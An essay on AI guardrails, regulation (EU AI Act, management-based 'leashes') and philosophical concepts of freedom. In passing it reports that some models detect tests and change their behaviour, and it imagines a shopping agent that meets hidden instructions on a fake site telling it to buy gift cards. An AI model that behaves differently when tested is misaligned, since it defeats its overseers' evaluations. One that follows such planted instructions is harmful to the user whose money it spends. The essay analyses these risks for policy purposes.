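# Can guardrails keep AI beneficial without reducing human freedom?

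## Advanced AI, guardrails and the argument to be tested

In AI policy, a guardrail is a limit on what an AI system, its maker or its user may do. Engineers build some guardrails into software, companies write some into their own policies, and legislatures enact others as law. Politicians, AI companies and campaigners who disagree about much else now all call for guardrails, and they tend to promise that the right ones will allow the benefits of AI, stop its harms and leave people free. Whether guardrails can do all three depends first on what kind of AI system they have to limit.

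### Frontier models, agents and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best known are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, a very large collection of simple units arranged in layers that pass numbers from one to the next. Training sets the strength of the connections between the units. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and a formula called the loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. The training program then adjusts the connection strengths, which engineers call parameters or weights, to reduce the loss slightly. It repeats this for months over vast quantities of text.

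Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as a list of instructions, so an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability has no line of code to delete. The law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum note in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that configuration choices during training can also make the results vary wildly. And because the model is essentially a prediction machine, it keeps predicting even when it has too little information. Bryson (2024), in *Guardrails*, says this is why chatbots "hallucinate", producing random guesses that sound as fluent and confident as true sentences.

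After a model's initial training, developers refine it for particular tasks, teach it to refuse some requests and let it use more computing power on an answer. Much of the recent progress comes from this stage, called post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. *AI Safety* (2026), a post on a law blog, quotes the survey's summary, which says that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, both results are out of date, as agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have moved on from competition questions to famous open problems in mathematics.

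Two other findings of the survey bear more directly on guardrails. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, performance was uneven, with failures at tasks as simple as counting objects, and usefulness and risk were closely linked, because gains in performance amplify the potential risks. In computer security, the clearest case, the same skill at finding flaws in a program can help its owner repair them or a criminal exploit them.

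An AI agent is an AI system that not only answers questions but also acts, for example by running code, browsing the web or making purchases. A person can read a chatbot's bad advice and ignore it, but an agent may have already sent an email before anyone has had a chance to check it.

In a staged release, a few vetted users get a model first, and access widens as safeguards improve. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after initially limiting it to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, according to *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government wanted time to assess what the model could do. It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities.

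Staged release works only while the company keeps the model on computers it controls. Some developers instead publish the trained parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Users can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, another summary of the February survey, singles out open-weight models as the ones whose misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

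### From the roadside barrier to three kinds of limit

Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of "guardrail" to 1860. On a road, a guardrail marks the edge of the safe course and keeps vehicles from going over it. Once installed, it stays in one place and protects people without anyone having to watch it.

The comparison with AI is weaker on those last two features. Coglianese and Crum think the comparison misleads regulators, because nobody can fix a rail beside a road whose course is still unknown. They would rather have firms keep AI on a flexible "leash" under constant human supervision. The digital agency dxw debated internally whether to drop the word, and its *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) records another difference. When a physical barrier fails, people can usually see the damage and work out where it gave way, but a software filter that lets a dangerous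 request through leaves no visible damage.

In one respect, though, the guardrail metaphor is more accurate than its critics allow. Bryson, reviewing a book on guardrails by Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, stresses their point that guardrails are not walls, because people can climb over them or move them. By Bryson's account, the guardrails on language models work the same way. They nudge the model towards acceptable output but cannot guarantee it.

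*AI is Like…*, a literature review of AI metaphors, argues that the choice of metaphor can affect policy agendas and even how well legal frameworks work. The word "guardrail" is poor at showing where a limit is located. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry, *Guardrails*, puts policies, technical safeguards and human oversight under a single definition. Separating them by location helps show who can change a limit and who can get round it.

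A guardrail can be built into the software. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, sends some requests to less capable models, so the user still gets an answer. Requests about cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, and biology requests that the system flags go to Opus 5.

A guardrail can be a company policy. For example, OpenAI restricted who could use its preview of GPT-5.6. The government had asked for that restriction, so the policy was not entirely the company's own, and the same is true of many company policies.

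A guardrail can also be a law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI practices outright. In 2023, Italy's data protection regulator went further and temporarily banned ChatGPT, though Coglianese and Crum remark that a ban on a whole technology is more of a roadblock than a guardrail.

A company can change the first two kinds on its own in an afternoon. A law takes longer to make or repeal, and it also binds companies that never agreed to it.

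### How the word spread

The guardrail metaphor was used in politics well before AI became a political issue. Anderson, in *Guardrails*, traces one strand to "No Guardrails", a March 1993 *Wall Street Journal* editorial about social guardrails in which Daniel Henninger mourned a more settled America. The AI sense became popular thirty years later, with ChatGPT, and Bryson recalls that guardrails on generative AI were "all the rage" in 2023. That year the US senator Chuck Schumer called for "government-imposed guardrails", and Coglianese and Crum observe that people soon used the term for virtually any proposal to govern AI.

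President Donald Trump's remarks in 2026 show how broadly the word "guardrails" can be used. In May, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had discussed working together on guardrails. When a reporter asked what kind, Trump answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). In July he told CNBC that "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible", as Subramanian reported in *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’*. By mid-September he was playing down the need for new guardrails while prominent industry figures asked for more oversight, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026).

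Trump then gave *60 Minutes* an interview, which CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) dates to 8 November, days after his party had lost both houses of Congress. He said "I don't mind guardrails," so long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) added that it remained unclear what level of safeguard he had in mind. Many other people who use the word are also unclear about the level they mean.

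### The argument in four premises

Companies and campaigners have filled in more of the detail, in different ways. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. It says the choices ahead must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the practical request that AI laboratories agree on limits and that safeguards come before each increase in capability.

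The limits are to be "evolving" ones. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This seems too harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards before a model passes a threshold would be a real limit if somebody other than the company judged the demonstration. But Downes has found the proposal's weak spot, since the firmness of an evolving limit depends on who decides when to change it.

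Campaigners want much stricter guardrails. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* also promises controllable AI that will protect individual liberty and preserve self-governance. To achieve this, it would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. It also asks for off-switches on powerful systems and independent oversight in place of industry self-regulation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which similarly aims to keep humans in charge of AI, is backed by groups as different as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

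These versions share the claim that AI governance can rely on guardrails that keep AI beneficial without reducing human freedom. The claim depends on four premises.

1. People can state the harms and the losses of freedom that matter clearly enough to write limits against them.
2. Engineers, companies and governments can make those limits hold.
3. The limits cost less freedom than they protect.
4. Some institution can enforce the limits, and something else can restrain that institution.

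The conclusion depends on all four. They may hold for one harm and fail for another, so a verdict on limiting help with biological weapons may not apply to limiting chatbots that flatter lonely teenagers.

Stating a harm clearly is more difficult than it sounds. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a rule that forbids AI developers to use any racial variable. The rule is clear, but a model can still learn to discriminate by using something that correlates with race, such as a postal code. The rule may even make matters worse, because a developer who cannot look at race cannot check whether the model treats people differently by race. Freedom is also hard to define, because the word has several meanings and a limit can protect freedom in one sense while reducing it in another. If people cannot state what they want to prevent, their rules will either forbid the wrong thing or be so vague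 that whoever applies them in effect makes the law. Governance would then depend on case-by-case judgement, and users and companies would have little way of knowing in advance what was allowed.

A well-drafted limit can still fail in practice. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the February survey published by AAP, says that many safeguards are improving but that current ways of managing risk "remain fallible". Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes good test results less reliable. Human oversight can fail too. In 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona 5.6 seconds before the fatal collision, but could not determine what it had detected. The person responsible for taking over was allegedly watching television on a phone.

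If guardrails fail, the public gets a poor deal, because careful people accept the restrictions while determined people get around them. Governments would then have two options. They could ban companies from building or releasing the most dangerous models, which is roughly what the campaigners already want for superintelligence. Or they could allow the models and prepare for the damage, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure and developing tools that detect AI-generated content. IISD reports that the February survey recommends such preparation in any case.

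Guardrails that work perfectly might still restrict people too much. For example, a hospital's security engineer may want to find the holes in the hospital's network before an attacker does. Anthropic's rerouting gives the engineer the weaker model, as it would an attacker. This helps keep patients' records private but makes the engineer's work harder. The gain and the loss are hard to compare because the loss is small and spread over a great many users, while any harm from an attack would be large and fall on a few. Even if the losses outweighed the gains, the guardrails would not necessarily be wrong, since societies often choose to give up some freedom for safety. But supporters could no longer say that guardrails work "without reducing human freedom", and would have to defend the trade openly.

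Guardrails are hard to enforce because regulators often know less about a model than its developer does, so they may be unable to tell when a company has broken a limit. The company can tell, but it has a commercial interest in selling the model. Bryson holds that good guardrails need legitimacy, meaning roots in social structures, and thinks it is very bad that corporations, and sometimes governments, increasingly encode limits in inflexible digital form. Guardrails need an enforcer because a company can otherwise drop them when a rival pulls ahead, but an enforcer that nobody can restrain is another unchecked power. For example, a government that can ask for "trusted partners" to get the strongest models first could, under worse leadership or just under pressure, try to influence who counts as trusted.

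## Fixed rules, thresholds and duties to manage risk

Whether lawmakers can state a harm clearly enough to limit it depends partly on the kind of limit. Road law has at least three kinds. It bans driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood. It requires an extra licence to drive a vehicle above a certain weight. In some countries, a haulage company must also run its own system for keeping exhausted drivers off the road and show that system to inspectors.

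The alcohol limit is a bright-line rule, a fixed rule that bans or requires a specified act whatever the circumstances. The weight limit is a threshold. AI thresholds are usually based on ability, and a capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The haulage company's duty is an example of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to find, control and document its own risks, subject to outside inspection.

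Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify such rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Some rules prescribe how the firm acts, and others limit the harm that results. Management-based rules apply earlier, when the firm is planning, and let it choose its own methods. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) warns that people sometimes mislabel management-based rules as "performance-based". The distinction matters because a firm can fully comply with a planning duty and still have a terrible accident.

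### How the EU AI Act uses all three

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and then treating them worse for it) and scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act's bans have also covered "nudifiers". *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which forbids AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban plainly covers an app sold for undressing people in photographs. But most image generators have other purposes, and for these the ban applies only if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This fixed rule therefore includes a duty to manage risk,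 because whether a general image generator is illegal depends on how well its maker has done so.

The older bans are not clear-cut either. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The first ban listed concerns manipulative techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause significant harm, and someone has to decide when advertising meets that description. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the bans began to apply, and the guidelines are not binding.

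Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion) to train counts as having "high-impact capabilities" and therefore as posing systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole market or society. This number is convenient because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more models that it should cover. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

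A model that crosses the threshold is still legal, but its developer must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, and here those duties are to manage risk.

Article 9 sets out a fuller version of that duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It requires a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The maker of a recruitment tool would list the foreseeable risks, perhaps that the tool gives lower scores to people who took time off to raise children. It would estimate how serious those risks are in normal use and in likely misuse, such as an employer treating the score as final. It would then adopt and test countermeasures, add any risks discovered after the sale, and repeat the process. The duties on high-risk systems start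 in December 2027 at the earliest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an announcement of the amended law, so nobody knows yet how well this works.

### The argument for leashes

Coglianese and Crum think AI regulation should rely mostly on the third kind of limit, duties to manage risk. They call this management-based regulation a "leash", prefer it to a guardrail, and state three premises in its favor.

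Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for one set of rules. Regulators generalise, so they need a fairly stable class of products that cause similar problems for similar reasons. AI systems include cancer detectors, film recommenders and chatbots, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 risks from them. This is a good argument against a single rule for all AI, but a much weaker one against a fixed rule for a single use. Coglianese and Crum concede this in a footnote, saying that an AI-assisted car brake could reasonably face the same test as any other brake.

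Their second premise is that AI changes too fast. Developers reconfigure models and users find new uses for them, so a rule that prescribes a design may be obsolete within a year or two. But harms often change more slowly than the technology. A faked intimate picture does much the same harm to the person in it whichever model produced it, so a rule about such pictures can outlast several generations of rules about model design.

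The third premise is that regulators know less than firms. A regulator who bans racial variables may not foresee that postcodes can stand in for race, or that developers need the banned data to check for discrimination. Similarly, somebody had to look at applicants' sex to notice that Amazon's experimental hiring tool, trained on records of mostly male applicants, was recommending too many men. Amazon then abandoned the tool.

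A duty to test for unequal results would have worked better than the ban in both cases, but it would not have settled how much inequality is too much. A legislature that cannot answer that question can leave it to the firm through management-based regulation, which requires the firm to write a management plan. The firm will then decide, probably in a document that the applicants never see.

Coglianese and Lazer give the general theory behind the argument. If a regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it should limit the harm. If firms are all alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. Management-based regulation makes most sense where neither is true, and AI looks like such a case. But they add that the regulator must be able to make firms include the public's goals in their plans and then carry out those plans. Otherwise, firms will probably skip the costly parts.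 The case for leashes relies on this condition as an unstated fourth premise, and the evidence from other industries mainly concerns it.

### Toxic chemicals and fruit juice

Coglianese and Crum cite two studies to show that management-based regulation can reduce risk. The larger is Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007). In the 1990s, 14 American states began to require factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Other states did not, so Bennear could use records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those with and without the duty. Plants with the duty cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash cite a companion study by Bennear, which found that plants required to plan cut releases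 by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

This is surprising given how little some of these laws demanded. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the Massachusetts law required firms to write a plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but not to follow the plan or show it to the public. One explanation is that planning helps firms find savings. A manager who has to trace every chemical through the plant may find that some of it is being wasted.

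The other study, Minor and Parrett (2017), *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, looked at what happened when the US government required juice makers to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a food company identifies the stages where contamination could occur, sets a limit at each one, monitors it and records what it did when something went wrong. The study used official records of illness from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among cases the rule should affect with the change in a comparison group, so that trends common to both cancel out. The rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

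The result is real, but it covers only juice. The juice rule also combined a leash with a fixed threshold, which required processors to cut the relevant germs at least 100,000-fold. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the planning and how much from the threshold.

*Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, gives less favourable evidence about the US Department of Agriculture's HACCP rule. The department estimated that the rule would cost industry $2.2 billion over 20 years and admitted it could not predict how much illness the rule would prevent. A study four years later found the costs could "plausibly exceed" the benefits.

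Coglianese and Nash also reviewed three studies of gentler schemes. A survey of 3,200 factories compared those that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted with those that had no such systems. The adopters reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and the prevention of spills and leaks, but did not differ significantly on other measures. Metal-finishing firms in a voluntary federal programme reduced their pollution, but much of the reduction came before the programme started. The Charles River in Boston became cleaner, but ordinary enforcement actions were responsible for a large share of the improvement. Coglianese and Nash concluded that results ranged from clearly positive to nonexistent, and that such strategies were too unreliable to be "the mainstay" of environmental protection. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese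 call the gains from flexible rules in general "marginal and at times only potential".

Coglianese has made more cautious claims about pollution than about AI, where the 2025 article says that a leash "will always be needed". The two positions are compatible, because a modest tool may still be the best one available when the others fit badly. Researchers could tell that planning worked for chemicals and juice because they had data on pounds of chemicals and numbers of sick people. The theoretical case for leashing AI, however, rests on the harms being hard to count, and if they are, it will also be hard to tell whether the leash is working.

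### Who holds the other end

Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that a regulatory leash works only if someone oversees it. They warn that firms may "go through the motions", producing the required analyses without changing anything, so they want regulators or third parties to audit them. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing before the fatal Arizona crash. They may be right, but the car already had a person in it whose whole job was to supervise it, and that person did not prevent the crash.

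Food inspectors can take samples of a company's meat as well as read its plan. An AI regulator that can only read documents has to rely on the firm's account of its own product, so it would need access to the model and people able to test it. Regulators would also find it hard to recognise a bad plan, because of the same knowledge gap that makes it hard for them to write good rules.

The bigger worry is whether firms will make changes that aren't profitable. Planning duties work well when they uncover profitable improvements, but many participants at the workshop behind Coglianese and Nash's article doubted that planning alone could push firms into large investments or a different business strategy. An AI company has a financial reason to fix a chatbot that gives customers wrong refunds, but not to hold back a finished model for six months while a rival releases one. A management duty will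 therefore probably produce many changes of the first kind and few of the second, unless a regulator can order the delay.

Paperwork is a burden in itself. One workshop participant guessed that a single federal rule on chemical accidents took up close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year. A large AI company can handle this kind of work more easily than a start-up can, so even a flexible rule may favour dominant firms.

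### Harms clear enough to ban

For some harms, campaigners want outright bans rather than risk plans. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent signatories launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The call left the exact lines to governments, but its organisers gave examples, including bans on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

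The nuclear example is the stronger of the two because the forbidden act is easy to describe, hardly anyone loses a legitimate use of AI, and one mistake could be irreparable. The risk of irreparable harm is the strongest reason not to rely on a leash, since a risk-management cycle depends on learning from what goes wrong, and a government could learn little from an accidental nuclear war. Self-improvement is harder to define. Engineers use AI to write the software that trains the next AI, so any rule would have to define "significantly" and specify what a human must do to authorise the improvement. The danger may be just as grave, but a ban would need the same kind of case-by-case judgement that Article 5 already requires for manipulation.

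Coglianese and Crum accept that leashes and guardrails can be combined, although the title of their article, *Leashes, not guardrails*, suggests a choice between them. They give the example of a chatbot that a user asks for instructions on self-harm. The law could require the chatbot to respond with details of a crisis line, while the developer keeps looking for dangers that nobody has listed. The US National Academies likewise found, in their 2018 study of high-hazard industries, that regulators tend to use management rules alongside rules aimed at specific sources of risk.

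In their 2024 book, *Guardrails*, Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger examine how societies guide human decisions. They distrust quick technical fixes that take decisions away from people, and they want guardrails that can adapt. Supporters of leashes also value flexibility, but Coglianese and Crum mainly want it so that firms can innovate, whereas Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want it so that individuals can choose. A management plan could give a company all the latitude it wants without giving its users any.

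### An agent with a payment card

Suppose someone gives an AI agent a payment card and asks it to buy the household's groceries and book a summer holiday. The agent might misread the dates and buy a non-refundable ticket. It might also come across a fraudulent website with hidden instructions to buy gift cards.

A bright-line rule could require the user's approval for every payment an AI agent makes. Anyone can check from the payment records whether a company has obeyed it. But the rule makes the agent much less useful, and a person who has to approve 40 grocery orders will soon approve them without looking. If the rule covers only payments above €50, the agent can spend €490 without approval by making ten payments of €49. A monthly cap limits the total, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing within it.

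A capability threshold does not fit this case well, because the danger depends more on what the agent can access than on how capable it is. A weak agent with access to a pension account can do more damage than a highly capable one with €20. Coglianese and Crum say that the strength of a leash should depend on the surroundings as well as the dog. Here, that would mean stricter duties when an agent can access more than a certain sum of money.

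A management duty would require the provider to look for possible failures in advance, such as fake shops, duplicate orders and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and then watch for new ones. To judge roughly when such a duty is justified, Coglianese and Crum ask whether a human doing the same job would be regulated. People who handle other people's money usually are. But the provider may earn commission from the shops where the agent buys, and then it will not see slightly overpriced groceries as a risk, even though the user loses a few euros a week and probably never finds out.

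The EU examples would mostly not cover this agent. Article 5 would apply only if the agent manipulated its user into significant harm. Article 9 would not apply because shopping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the computing threshold is meant for much larger dangers than a wasted holiday. Users would have to rely on consumer and payments law for protection.

A sensible design would combine fixed rules, thresholds and duties. It would have a few fixed rules, such as a spending cap that the agent cannot raise, a record of every purchase and a way to withdraw the card at once. Larger sums would bring stricter checks. The provider would have to look for failures that the rules do not cover, and an outsider could inspect the purchase records for favouritism. This leaves open whether the law or each user should set the cap. A legal cap of €200 a month would protect careless users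 but also stop careful ones from allowing more. Letting users set their own cap would preserve that choice, but some people will set it high enough for the agent to spend all their money.

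## Four meanings of human freedom

If the law caps an AI agent's spending at €200 a month, a user who wants to allow €300 is less free in the plainest sense. But the cap also limits what the agent's provider can do with the user's money, and voters can press their representatives to repeal it. Whether the cap reduces freedom therefore depends on what "freedom" means. According to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, historians of ideas have recorded more than two hundred senses of the word. Four matter most for AI: non-interference, non-domination, autonomy and collective self-government.

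### Non-interference

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, described "negative" freedom, which people have to the extent that nobody obstructs them. Only other people can take it away, for example by locking someone in a cell, so being unable to jump ten feet into the air doesn't make a person unfree. Blocking an option reduces this freedom even if the person doesn't want that option. Otherwise, as Berlin argued elsewhere, prisoners could free themselves by learning to enjoy prison.

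Berlin traced this idea through liberals such as John Stuart Mill, who wrote that the only freedom deserving the name is "that of pursuing our own good in our own way". Neither thought this freedom could be unlimited. Berlin wrote that "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows", and Mill accepted that the law may use force to stop people from depriving others of the same freedom.

Non-interference is flawed as the only standard of freedom because it ignores who is in charge. Berlin admitted that a despot who leaves his subjects alone meets the standard, because "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" are separate questions. Similarly, if a company could delete anyone's messages but never did, its users would by this standard be exactly as free as if it had no such power.

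### Non-domination

Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, thinks that a power to interfere with people's choices at will makes them unfree even if nobody uses it. He works in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. He takes Berlin's picture of freedom as a set of open doors and adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. People can then walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them. A slave with a kindly master is in this position, and so, to some degree, is an employee whose boss can fire people for any reason.

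*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses Pettit's earlier three-part definition. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

A law can interfere with people and still meet this standard. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", people who lose out from a law should be able to see the result as bad luck, not as the work of a hostile or indifferent will. That requires citizens to share control over their government through elections, limits on officials' powers, and ways to challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

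One objection is that nearly everyone has some power to interfere with somebody. A neighbour could slash my tyres tonight. Swan (2003), in *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*, defends republican freedom but thinks that treating every such ability as domination is much too strong. Pettit can reply that domination is a matter of degree and is greatest when interfering is easy and safe, whereas the neighbour risks arrest. This reply is reasonable, but it means that nobody can say how free people are without knowing how well the police and courts work.

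*Freedom and Actual Interference* also disputes one of Pettit's reasons for wanting a new definition of freedom, which is that non-interference cannot explain how laws make people freer. The paper replies that a law can interfere a little while preventing greater interference, just as an act can cause some pain but more pleasure. This reply seems right, but it does not address the kindly master, who isn't interfering with anyone.

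### Autonomy

Autonomy is the ability to form one's own aims and judgments and to act on them. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that an autonomous person is a "(part) author of his own life". In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) develops this idea into two conditions. People must be able to act for good reasons, and their decisions must fit reasonably well with their wider commitments and plans.

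Graff imagines a social media user, Alice, who logs in one evening, sees pictures of friends at parties, feels dissatisfied, and clicks on an advertisement for concert tickets. If Alice had planned to spend such evenings learning French, one concert would hardly matter, but after a year of evenings like this she would know no French and would have spent the time in ways that suited an advertiser.

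In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Green also worries about dependence. Green calls people who delegate everything to AI "enslaved masters" who would still choose their goals but never the means of reaching them.

Using autonomy as the only standard raises the question of who decides which aims are really a person's own. Philosophers discuss the case of a "deferential wife" who willingly puts her husband's wishes first because of how she was brought up. If autonomy only requires her desires to be consistent with one another, she is autonomous, which seems wrong. But a stricter definition may require someone else to judge that her stated wishes are not truly hers.

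Berlin feared that rulers could use that second answer to claim they know what people's "real" selves want, force people to act accordingly, and call the result freedom. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation" and thought that coercing people for their own good may sometimes be justified but is still coercion. Green comes close to this danger in saying that "voluntarily" choosing dependence on AI is no excuse and that we owe it to people to stop them from selling themselves into slavery. A government that applied this reasoning to chatbots could take a useful tool away from an adult and claim to have liberated them.

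### Collective self-government

Collective self-government is the power of a people to decide its common affairs and to reverse its decisions. It concerns another of Berlin's questions, "By whom am I ruled?" Berlin thought the wish to take part in governing might be older than the wish to be left alone. Some liberals have wanted both. Cromartie writes in *Hobbes, Constant, and Berlin on Liberty* that Benjamin Constant combined a sphere of absolute individual rights with support for active citizenship.

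The same concern applies to companies that govern through software. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) argues that such power is legitimate only if it serves justified ends, follows proper procedures and is held by someone with the authority to use it. A well-run platform could meet the first two conditions but not the third.

But a self-governing people can also be oppressive. Berlin pointed out that a democracy may take away liberties its citizens would have kept under some other system. If a parliament voted to make every chatbot report its users' political opinions, the people would still be governing themselves, but many would be afraid to discuss politics with a chatbot.

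### Four cases

These definitions often agree, so it helps to look at cases where they might not.

In the first case, an AI administrator runs a city and can overrule any resident's decision about work, housing or business. Residents cannot remove it, but it is benevolent and has never overruled anyone. In the second, a video app's recommender learns that arguments keep people watching. Over a year, it turns a user who came for gardening videos into one who wants political quarrels, without blocking anything or showing anything false. In the third, a welfare office uses an algorithm that refuses claims for housing benefit and allows no appeal. In the fourth, an elected legislature requires cars to test the driver's breath and not to start if the driver is drunk.

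| Case | Non-interference | Non-domination | Autonomy | Collective self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI administrator | Free | Unfree | Free, unless people start acting to please it | Unfree |
| Recommender | Free | Disputed | Less free | Free, unless it sways voters at large |
| Benefits algorithm | Unclear | Unfree | Less free if the refusal wrecks people's plans | Depends on whether voters can change it |
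| Drunk driver's car | Driver less free, other road users freer | Free, if citizens control the law | Little affected | Free |

The AI administrator is a software version of Berlin's liberal despot. It does not reduce freedom understood as non-interference, and it reduces freedom understood as autonomy only when people start adjusting their plans to what they think it will tolerate. *Lecture II* (2024), the companion to Lazar's first lecture, argues that even an AI ruler with good ends needs proper authority.

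Pettit's doorkeeper, however, has to be an agent. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. If that is true of the administrator, whoever can reprogram it dominates the city. If nobody can reprogram it, the residents may not be dominated, but they have completely lost their self-government. The claim that algorithms have no will is also easier to accept for a sorting formula than for an AI agent that makes plans and pursues goals.

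The recommender is a problem mainly for autonomy, because users keep all their options while their reasons for choosing among them change. Graff compares this wrong to negligence. Many people would call it manipulation, but Graff objects that manipulation normally requires an intention, and it is hard to say who had one. The company may have wanted only revenue, its employees may not have planned the effect, and whether an algorithm can intend anything is highly controversial. A platform that predictably puts its users' autonomy at risk is to blame whatever anyone intended, just as a landlord is to blame when a neglected building collapses on its tenants.

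Under non-interference, it is unclear whether the benefits algorithm makes claimants less free. Berlin said that people who lack money are unfree only if other people's arrangements are keeping them poor. The welfare office has made an arrangement, but refusing to pay someone's rent is not obviously the same as obstructing them. Under non-domination, the loss of freedom is much clearer, because without an appeal the office can make mistakes and face no consequences. European data protection law recognises this problem. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) cites Article 22 of that law, which declares a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing".

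It matters a great deal who controls the car's lock. Pettit holds that everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at once, so nobody has a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they like. Driving drunk is not a basic liberty for much the same reason. But if the manufacturer could also use the lock to immobilise the car of any customer who criticised the company, sober drivers would depend on its goodwill, even if it never used that power.

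### From influence to domination

Hamilton argues in *Digital Domination* that AI already makes people unfree in Pettit's sense. The companies behind social media feeds and targeted advertising can influence what people do and think. Users can do little to hold these companies to account, and governments struggle to because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly. Hamilton concludes that the companies dominate their users even if they never abuse their power.

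In one of Hamilton's examples, a man shops online for an engagement ring in a private browsing window because he fears that ring advertisements will appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has obstructed him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid a power he cannot control. Hamilton compares this to a slave flattering a master. TikTok is a more serious example. Many Americans feared that its Chinese owner, ByteDance, could promote or hide content in ways that harmed their country, and they would have had no way to hold it to account.

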